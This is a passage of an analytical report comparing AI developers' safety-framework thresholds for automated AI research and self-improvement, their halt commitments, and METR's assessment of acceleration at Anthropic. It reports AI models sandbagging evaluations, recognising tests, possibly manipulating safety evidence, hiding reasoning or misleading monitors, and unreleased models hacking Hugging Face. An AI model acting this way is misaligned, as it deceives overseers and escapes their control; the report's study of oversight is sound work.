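Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.0, September 2025) sets "critical capability levels", each defined as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular path. Two concern machine learning research and development. A model reaches the acceleration level once developers have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers working to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost.

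Both definitions are ambiguous. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions in this version, but it gives neither a multiple nor a period for "substantially". "Any team" could mean at least one team, perhaps one with narrow and repetitive work, or it could mean every team. A model might reach the level years earlier on the first reading than on the second.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, followed on 17 April. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, Google merged its rules on machine learning research with its rules on misalignment. The merger makes sense because models that do AI research pose a risk of sabotage. Google also added "tracked capability levels" below the critical ones. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes one such level for misalignment.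 Google therefore appears to have an early warning level in the merged area, just as Anthropic has given one up.

Other developers' coverage is less consistent. Among the twelve policies that METR compared in 2025, Amazon's had a threshold for AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models. Microsoft's included AI research among the expert tasks that a model with "advanced autonomy" could complete alone. Meta's policy at the time concentrated on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's on malicious use and loss of control. None of the policies came from a company in mainland China, though Chinese developers may have internal limits. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 comparison does not show which companies lack a threshold now.

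The main definitions compare as follows:

| Policy | What the model can do | Whose work it matches | How fast progress runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, v2.2, May 2025 | None | An entry-level remote researcher (AI R&D-4) | Two average years of 2018–2024 scaling in one year (AI R&D-5) |
| Anthropic, v3.4, July 2026 | None | All research scientists and engineers, within a factor of five on cost | Twice the pace without AI, with AI plausibly a substantial cause |
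| OpenAI, v2, April 2025 | A superhuman research-scientist agent ("Critical") | A mid-career engineer assisting every researcher ("High") | A generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months ("Critical") |
| Google, v3.0, September 2025 | None | Any team working to improve AI, at comparable cost | Substantially faster than historical rates |

### Ability, jobs and speed

Only OpenAI defines a threshold purely by what a model can do. With such a definition, a developer can test a new model before its researchers start using it, and so before the model has sped up their work. But there is no agreed test for a superhuman scientist, and a model might deliberately do badly on one. OpenAI calls this "sandbagging" and says it would either find a way to draw out the model's real ability or assume a cautious upper estimate of it.

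A test of ability can also miss acceleration that comes from running many agents at once. Thousands of agents running small experiments might greatly speed up a company's research, even if none of them would appear superhuman when tested alone.

Comparison with human jobs is more intuitive, and a company has plenty of evidence about what its own staff do. But full replacement is a strict standard. If AI does 95% of the research and a few people still choose the experiments, the model has not replaced the entire research staff, even though the company would be in serious trouble without it. Such a company would reach Clymer and colleagues' marker much earlier, when giving up its AI agents would hurt it more than laying off half its researchers.

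Replacement also depends on price. A model that could do all of Anthropic's research at ten times the cost of the staff would fall short of the threshold. If computing prices then fell far enough, the same model would cross it with no change in its abilities. Including price is reasonable because automated research is more likely to spread through a company if it is cheap, but a single test before release can go out of date.

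Replacing human researchers with AI does not guarantee faster AI progress, since chips may still be the bottleneck. In that case, crossing a job-based threshold would signal weaker human oversight but not an intelligence explosion.

A threshold based on the speed of AI progress most directly addresses the danger that testing and oversight will fall behind, and it applies however AI produces the acceleration. But it requires the company to measure progress and explain its cause, and the policies differ in how much proof they demand. OpenAI's lagging indicator requires the model to be "causing" the faster improvement, but the framework doesn't explain how to separate the model's contribution from that of new chips. Anthropic asks only whether automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic's rule is better for a safety policy because it favours caution when the cause is uncertain.

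Faster progress is also the last of these signs to appear. Anthropic partly corrects for this by counting expected as well as observed acceleration. Google's acceleration level depends on progress having already sped up, and OpenAI's lagging indicator adds a period of confirmation.

### Does "Critical" come too late?

OpenAI's definition has attracted the most detailed criticism. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the "Critical" threshold is too permissive, that nobody can measure it, and that OpenAI alone decides whether a model has met it.

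The argument that OpenAI's lagging indicator comes too late is based on how much progress could happen before it is met. The framework doesn't say how long "several months" is, but if it means six, progress at five times the 2024 pace would equal 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace. At twice the 2024 pace, the multiple that Anthropic uses, it would equal 12 months. In OpenAI's own example, each generation takes four weeks. At that rate, the company could build six successive models before the indicator was met, each as large an improvement over the last as o3 was over o1.

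Even this assumes that the pace holds steady at five times, whereas a self-sustaining loop would keep accelerating. In the growth model from the previous section, with r at 1.5 and a first doubling that takes six months, progress reaches five times its starting pace after about 23 months. Six months later, when a company would get its confirmation, progress in the model has already become infinite. Real growth would have limits, but a long confirmation period suits gradual acceleration and is least useful against the runaway growth that worries OpenAI.

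Under the wording of OpenAI's framework, the indicators are alternatives, so a superhuman research agent, the leading indicator, would put the model at "Critical" as soon as it existed, even if progress had not yet sped up. The 30 months apply only if the leading indicator fails to give a warning. The model should reach "High" earlier still, and OpenAI describes that level as a sign that self-improvement may be beginning to accelerate.

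This addresses the arithmetic but not the criticism. Until OpenAI describes a test for the leading indicator, the reply depends on a warning that may never come. The framework defines the indicator only by the phrase about a superhuman agent and gives no benchmark, method or list of tasks. OpenAI and its critics could reasonably disagree about whether a given model qualified, and OpenAI would make the final decision. If AI accelerates research through large numbers of agents that are competent but not superhuman, the leading indicator might not be met until after the lagging one.

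Anthropic's threshold, a multiple of two, uses a different baseline and also requires signs that progress will accelerate further, so it is not simply two and a half times as strict. Its advantage on timing is that Anthropic can act on a forecast without waiting several months for confirmation.

The essay's argument about measurement is stronger. A risk must meet five criteria before OpenAI tracks it as closely as self-improvement, and one is that the company can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for harm. Yet the framework doesn't define a "generational" improvement or explain how to decide whether two improvements are equivalent. What counts as a generation depends partly on branding, because OpenAI chooses when to release a model and what to call it.

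The essay also argues that a fivefold acceleration might be lost in measurement error. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how quickly training algorithms become more efficient, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The top of that range is about three times the bottom, so a fivefold change should stand out, particularly if researchers use the same method before and after. A twofold change might be missed, which is a problem for the critics, because lowering the multiple would trigger the threshold earlier but make it harder to measure. Anthropic has accepted that tradeoff, and its repeated rewording suggests that it finds the measurement difficult.

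*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* found that self-improvement was the only tracked category without external evaluators in the published safety report for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions, so everyone involved works for the company or sits on its board.

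Companies sometimes make judgements that go against their own interests. In August 2026, shortly before a release, OpenAI announced that its forthcoming Astra model might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. But whether a model can break into a hardened system has a clear answer. Judging whether its research is "superhuman" leaves a company much more room to reach the answer that suits it.

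Anthropic's policy has the same weakness in another form. It requires outside review of a risk report if the public version is heavily redacted and the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic also consults on changes to the policy, can request a review at other times. Without such a request, the policy does not require Anthropic to show outsiders the evidence until the company has decided whether the model crossed the threshold, which is the decision that most needs checking.

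The essay proposes replacing OpenAI's definition with a rule to halt when a model's 50% time horizon, as METR measures it, passes two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation. The 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher would need to write a paper for a leading machine learning conference without AI.

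This would be clearer than "superhuman", and outsiders could check it. It would also take a lot of work, because evaluators would need a supply of tasks that take people two months each and reliable figures for how long people spend on them. Because it measures ability and not speed, it would work better as a definition of the leading indicator, which OpenAI does not define, than as the whole threshold.

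### How the policies score as commitments

Vague thresholds are common across the industry, not only for AI research. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies for the nonprofit SaferAI in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

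The criteria closest to thresholds come under risk analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues look for a stated risk tolerance, meaning how much harm a company will accept and with what probability. They also look for measurable signs of danger, such as test scores, each paired with a measurable standard for the safeguards that the company must have in place once it sees that sign. The policy should also explain why meeting the standard keeps the risk within the tolerance.

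The median score on this part was 17%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The RSI thresholds likewise rely on "superhuman", "substantially" and "dramatic". OpenAI's fivefold speed-up and Anthropic's doubling come closer to a measurable indicator, but neither company has published how it would measure whether its multiple has been reached. The policies also don't derive these numbers from a level of acceptable risk. For example, OpenAI doesn't explain why oversight should fail at five times the 2024 pace and not at three.

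These scores are limited evidence about RSI because they cover each policy as a whole, predate Anthropic's and Google's 2026 revisions, and measure whether the text contains a commitment, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. The benchmark is also demanding, since aviation and nuclear power had decades of accidents to learn from.

The companies could fix only part of the shortfall by copying one another. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. It would score 75% in risk governance, which covers matters such as audits and who makes decisions, but only 39% in risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four areas. Companies can copy the use of audit committees from other industries, but none of the twelve yet has a well-specified danger threshold for the others to copy.

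## What must a company do when it reaches the threshold?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all treat their thresholds as triggers for more safeguards, and none prohibits RSI outright. OpenAI comes closest, because it commits to "halt further development" at its "Critical" level, but it can resume once it has worked out which safeguards would be enough. Anthropic promises a list of safety projects and would delay only under conditions that depend on its rivals. Google DeepMind requires a written safety argument before it deploys a model widely.

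### Anthropic's plans for itself and for everyone else

As of 2 December 2026, Anthropic listed version 3.4 of its policy, from July, as current. For each threshold, the policy separates what the company "will" do on its own from what any frontier developer "should" do. Anthropic calls the "should" items industry-wide recommendations and writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

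At the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic will:

- complete ambitious research projects on defending itself against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that departs from its published principles for Claude;
- assess its models systematically for misalignment, partly by studying their inner workings;
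- make its own testers better at getting past its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug bounty programmes together;
- publish its progress in risk reports, subject to review by at least one outside expert.

The recommendations for the industry are much stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, enough to withstand most attacks by the most capable state hackers. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and the possibility that training has given the models dangerous goals. AI systems might by then have done much of the research behind the argument, so the developer should consider whether they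 have manipulated the evidence.

On security, Anthropic promises to do research, while advising the industry to have the security that the research aims for. It had already launched the research projects by April 2026. The logging plan is more substantial because it deals directly with people's loss of understanding. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing for investors in which Anthropic warned that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up the company's work. But the policy doesn't make any of the five plans a condition for continuing. If the logs had gaps, Anthropic would have to report the shortfall but wouldn't have to stop training.

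To justify continuing, Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. The report must estimate how much of each danger remains after the company's safeguards and explain why the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) supports its case on misalignment with eight claims, including that severe, pervasive misalignment the company doesn't know about is "very unlikely". It also lists ways the case could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

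Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer (the employee in charge of the policy) approve each report and make the final decision about development. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report afterwards. Their explicit approval is needed only when Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other developers would create much of the same risk anyway.

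Outside reviewers can criticise a risk report but can't block it. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, the trust must approve the choice of reviewer, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. One such review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low. METR saw a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's text, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted information.

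METR's review appeared on 5 November, more than two months after the report. Four days later, Anthropic published the safety documentation for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Reviews at that speed are useful for checking a company's reasoning, but too slow for deciding whether it should start using its next model.

The policy also doesn't make clear what happens if the company reaches the threshold before any particular model does. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a filing the next day, it said that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic plans to get outside review at the threshold, but its detailed rules require this only if a heavily redacted report covers a model that has itself crossed the threshold, or if the trust requests it. Zinner notes that Anthropic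 was still "evaluating the implications".

### The promise Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Anthropic's earlier policies included a commitment to halt. When the company rewrote the policy in October 2024, it said the new version maintained its commitment "not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy let the company deploy or store a model if its capabilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if the stronger safeguards were ready. If Anthropic needed those safeguards and couldn't introduce them right away, it had to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". So even the old promise allowed interim measures as an alternative to full safeguards or a stop. At the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, Anthropic also had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models with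 misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, effective 24 February 2026, replaced the commitment with the current division between company plans and industry recommendations. It dropped the affirmative case along with the lower threshold, though the risk reports now serve much of the same purpose. For sabotage by misaligned models, Anthropic "will detail" the risk in those reports and "expect[s]" to meet the recommended standard, but does not guarantee that it will.

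Anthropic says the danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, also argued that stopping alone would help nobody. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen"; it gave up the promise because it expected a conflict between pausing and competing.

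The argument is reasonable for dangers that any developer could create. If several companies are about to release models that help people make weapons, one company stopping may change little. The argument is less convincing for misalignment inside Anthropic. A misaligned Claude that trains its own successor adds a danger whatever other companies do, and Anthropic could remove that danger by stopping. It would still have to weigh that benefit against the influence and research it might lose.

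Anthropic kept two commitments to delay, both in an appendix about competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a delay could last only about as long as the lead. If Anthropic were six months ahead and its rivals kept working at the same pace, it would have roughly six months to make that argument before the policy allowed it to continue without one.

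Anthropic will also delay if it has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong safety argument, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. It must then match their protections before it continues.

Neither commitment applies to a close race in which at least one competitor has poor safeguards. A halt would harm Anthropic most in that situation, and every company would have reason to hurry. Uncertainty also favours continuing, because both commitments require good evidence about rivals, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information to tell which situation it is in.

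The company clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and version 3.4 adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the appendix doesn't cover. Neither statement commits the company to pausing, so outsiders can't hold it to doing so.

### OpenAI's halt, and how it ends

OpenAI has announced a rewrite of its framework, but the published text is still version 2, from April 2025. The framework's only specific requirement at the "High" level for self-improvement is security controls, including strict limits on access, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. For a model that reaches "High" in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment during large-scale internal deployment.

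The self-improvement category oddly lacks this second requirement. OpenAI defines "High" by a model's effect on all of the company's researchers, so a model at that level would almost certainly be in large-scale internal use. Another part of the framework partly addresses this by listing a report on safeguards against misalignment as a "potential response" for models that reach "High" in any category.

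At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI will halt development until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Taken literally, OpenAI could end the halt by writing down what it needs, before building any of it. The framework is stricter elsewhere, and requires a Critical model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. But it gives detailed examples only for the "High" standard, so OpenAI would have to write the Critical standard itself, then decide when it had met that standard and could resume development.

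OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The company's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can act without waiting for its recommendation. The board can reverse a decision.

The cybersecurity category has almost the same halt clause, and events in 2026 tested it. In July, after unreleased OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts thought OpenAI might already have passed its own red line. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model and described stronger safeguards for releasing it.

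In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached "Critical". But when it promised a revision in August 2026, it already had preliminary evidence that Astra might be at that level. The safeguards did include new monitoring with an overhead of about 20% of computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Still, the case suggests that OpenAI thinks it can proceed at "Critical" with enough protection, and it would probably read the self-improvement clause the same way.

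A later proposal, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, would apply earlier in development. OpenAI argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use. Developers would then have the written argument before the next model exists, which is when it is needed for RSI. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and is still writing the rules.

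### If a rival goes first

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its requirements in response to a rival. When OpenAI added this clause, Fortune (2025) reported that the company might release a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Experts in AI safety and security were divided over the new framework as a whole.

To use the clause, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own safeguards in that area, but only if:

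- the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges it;
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

The clause covers "the level of safeguards that we require". It doesn't mention the halt, but the framework lists the halt among its safeguard guidelines, so OpenAI could plausibly argue that a rival's conduct allows it to resume. The LessWrong essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes "a built-in escape hatch".

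For RSI, the condition about overall risk should make the clause very hard to use. Even if a rival is already running a self-improvement loop that it can't control, a second loop adds another line of systems that could become misaligned and gives both companies a reason to go faster. By contrast, a second model that helps people make a known pathogen may add little danger if a rival's public model already does so. OpenAI would also struggle to confirm what the rival had done, since the work would happen on the rival's own computers.

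The comparison with the rival offers much less protection, because if the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard is better. OpenAI's leadership would also decide whether the overall risk had increased, at a time when it believed the rival was pulling ahead.

Under their current policies, OpenAI must stop at "Critical" unless it can meet the conditions for continuing, while Anthropic may continue past its threshold unless evidence about its rivals requires a delay. OpenAI's rule is the stronger commitment, but it may apply much later, because one of its two indicators requires progress at five times the 2024 pace. If Anthropic relies heavily on rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead, it must get approval from both its board and its trust and explain in its risk report how it compared itself with competitors, a procedural check that OpenAI lacks.

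### Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind relies on security levels and safety cases. In February 2025, it recommended particularly high security for models that reach its critical levels in machine learning research (Google DeepMind, 2025). The recommended security levels are the minimum that Google thinks the whole field should apply, and some of its own practices may exceed them.

According to ConductAtlas, which summarises the framework, Google must show in its safety case that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and a corporate governance body must approve the case before the model becomes generally available. This requirement is firmer than Anthropic's list of projects, which does not make approval a condition of use. But the people who approve the safety case work within the company. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the analysis of the April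 2026 update, calls the new governance section thin and finds little external accountability.

### Models that never leave the company

A rule that only restricts release can't stop RSI, because the whole cycle can take place inside the company. If the rule forbids release until safeguards are ready, the company can comply by using the model only internally, where it may do more to accelerate AI research than it would as a product.

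*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November 2026, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They also said that some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning entirely or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

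Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release such models safely. One option under discussion was to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Others at the companies wanted to stop training new models altogether. Internal use protects the public from malicious customers, but a model that people can't reliably control would still have access to the company's code and computers and to the training of its successors.

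Mills's sources are anonymous, and she gives no test results that an outsider could check. But Anthropic accepted the central point. A spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The Hugging Face hack is more direct evidence, because unreleased models caused harm outside the company.

All three policies now reach inside the company to some extent:

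| Policy | During training | Internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, v3.4 | Responsible scaling officer approves "relevant" development decisions | Published analysis of models with significantly greater risks than earlier ones | Published analysis of significantly more capable models |
| OpenAI, v2 | Security controls at "High"; halt, then safeguards, at "Critical" | Tests of significant new agents, even if only employees use them | Sufficient safeguards at "High" |
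| Google, 2025 versions | Recommended security levels | Safety case for large-scale use at the critical levels for machine learning research | Safety case |

Google has the most direct rule on internal use. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety cases to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its critical levels for machine learning research, saying these deployments "can also pose risk". The rule's coverage depends on what counts as large-scale, since a small team with a lot of computing power might be enough to build a successor model.

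Anthropic's rule is mainly a duty to disclose. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed publicly. Its regular risk reports must also cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. This gives outsiders information that a rule that applied only at release would not. But the 30 days begin when Anthropic makes its determination, not when its researchers start using the model, and the company can keep using the model in the meantime. The August risk report describes a review before internal deployment, so in practice the company has an earlier check.

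OpenAI's framework has the strongest rule for training but a weaker one for disclosure. Its safeguards for Critical models apply during development even if the company never plans a release, and it can test a model partway through training if it forecasts a severe risk. However, OpenAI promises to publish its findings only for "major deployments". A model used only to help build the next one might never count as a major deployment, in which case the public would have no way of knowing whether OpenAI had applied the halt.

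## Has any company reached it?

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models. Five days earlier, METR had published the best outside evidence on that claim, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

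METR did not find full RSI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. However, Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

### What METR could see

From 12 August to 29 October, a small METR team worked inside Anthropic, putting in the hours of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Salvaggio wrote that Anthropic commissioned the assessment, but METR took no payment for it. Anthropic supplied only free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also kept sole control of its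 methods and conclusions.

Anthropic controlled the evidence and could decline individual requests from METR. METR neither asked for nor received access to unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own test scores. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

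Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could tell readers what kinds of evidence were missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, but not what that evidence showed. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

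The company's reason for withholding the evidence is plausible, since a rival could copy a method that made training more efficient, but it doesn't justify keeping the evidence from everyone. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that Congress ask for the full report, which would allow an outside check without making the details public.

### A doubling, within wide limits

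METR's main published evidence is an acceleration factor, which is how many times faster progress is than in a stated earlier period. METR calculated it from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI. The index combines results from many tests into one score per model. It estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability from the overall pattern of results, so it can compare models that took different tests. METR could also include models that Anthropic never released, by using the date when most employees got access to each one.

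METR found that these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes almost as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The true uncertainty is larger than the interval, which covers only the error in each model's score. A capability index has no natural unit, so someone has to decide whether going from 10% to 20% on a very hard test is as much progress as going from 60% to 80% on an easier one. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

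The factor also depends on which models are included, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, or that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would make the recent climb look steeper than it was. Anthropic may also have progressed slowly before October 2025, which would have the same effect.

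Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit a pattern of one large jump, with Mythos, followed by a return to the old pace. A sceptic could argue for that pattern using only the public models. Adding the newest of the unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for a recent Haiku model. A forum commenter replotted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) and found that a jump fits quite well if the trend also becomes 1.63 times as steep. Even this more sceptical reading implies a large acceleration, though less than a doubling.

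Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, and that a factor nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. Most but not all of the team agreed. The judgement also drew on the redacted evidence, so nobody can reproduce it from the published scores.

Some accounts overstate the finding's precision. Mowshowitz calls 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, but it is the range of values that would not have surprised the team. AP (2026) compares Anthropic's present speed with its speed "a year ago", but METR's comparison period was 19 months long and ended about a year before the assessment.

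The restriction to well-specified tasks matters more than either slip. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. A company could double its progress on those tasks while its models improved much more slowly at choosing a research direction, the step where Salvaggio and others expect the loop to stall. Anthropic's models also now do so well on many of its tests that those tests barely measure further improvement.

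### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. Much of the evidence METR used to weigh these explanations is redacted.

Anthropic's employees also disagreed about this. One told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI they now run far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

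If the pace of progress doubles and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.7, not 2. This is because progress without AI would still run at 1.2 times its old pace, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7. At METR's lower figure of 1.3, the same share would mean that AI multiplies the pace by only about 1.2.

### Code, staff polls and other company figures

The companies' own numbers are often much more dramatic. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. According to Anthropic, output per engineer was constant from 2021 to 2024 and started to climb in 2025, so 2025 doesn't belong in the baseline, which Tom's Hardware gives as 2021–2025.

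Lines of code overstate productivity because they measure quantity. Claude may need more lines than a person to do the same job, and when code takes little effort to produce, people ask for things they would not have bothered to write themselves. If Claude used twice as many lines for each function and half of the functions were of little use, eight times as much code would contain only twice as much useful work. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

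The increase still needs an explanation. An engineer who codes eight times as fast, but used to spend two-thirds of the week on other work, could finish only about 1.4 times as many projects, and would merge only about 1.4 times as much code if each project needed the usual amount. To merge eight times as much, engineers must be finishing many more projects, putting more code into each one, or both.

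METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated what the figure would mean if the new code were as good and as concise as code from before 2025. In every economic model he used, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. His assumption about quality is hard to accept because Anthropic doesn't share it.

On Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. AI research needs this skill, but the gain doesn't make the company's training 52 times as fast, because engineers have usually optimised the real code already and much of a training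 run's time goes on calculations that no rewrite can remove.

The share of research that Claude leads, 26% in August, is more relevant to the threshold, but it measures who leads the work and can't be converted into a speedup. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be lower, because Claude's work takes time, or higher, because AI also helps with the tasks that people lead. The figure is most useful when Anthropic repeats the measurement. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

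Anthropic's employees have also estimated their own gains in informal Slack polls, answering with emoji reactions. On average, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR reasonably treated this as very loose evidence, since its own research has found gaps between how productive people feel with AI and how productive they are. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier findings.

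OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using the newest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model. This is a better question than asking how many times faster AI makes them. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, reports that the median researcher would sacrifice 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. He estimates from those answers that researchers work about 1.3 times as fast.

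That conversion depends on how much a team loses when it shrinks. Tadepalli's numbers fit a rule in which output rises with the square root of headcount, so a team with 60% of its people still does 77% of the work. If output were proportional to headcount, the same answer would imply a factor of about 1.7. Both figures probably understate AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 could already write code well. If the alternative were having no AI at all, OpenAI's researchers might give up considerably more than 40% of their colleagues. The company could then be close to Clymer and colleagues' ability marker, which is half the research staff.

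Google has published less that can be compared. Tadepalli reads the research-automation results in its safety report on Gemini 4 as closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. These multiples sound alike but measure very different things:

| Estimate | Factor | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | 8 | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | 12 | How much faster employees feel they do their own work |
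| METR's survey, March 2026 | 2 | How much respondents think AI raises the value of their work |
| OpenAI's survey, as Tadepalli converts it | 1.3 | Researchers' speed with the newest AI, compared with GPT-5.2 |
| METR's assessment, October 2026 | About 2 | Growth in the capabilities of Anthropic's models |

Only the last of them measures what Anthropic's threshold is about.

### From "not yet" to "met"

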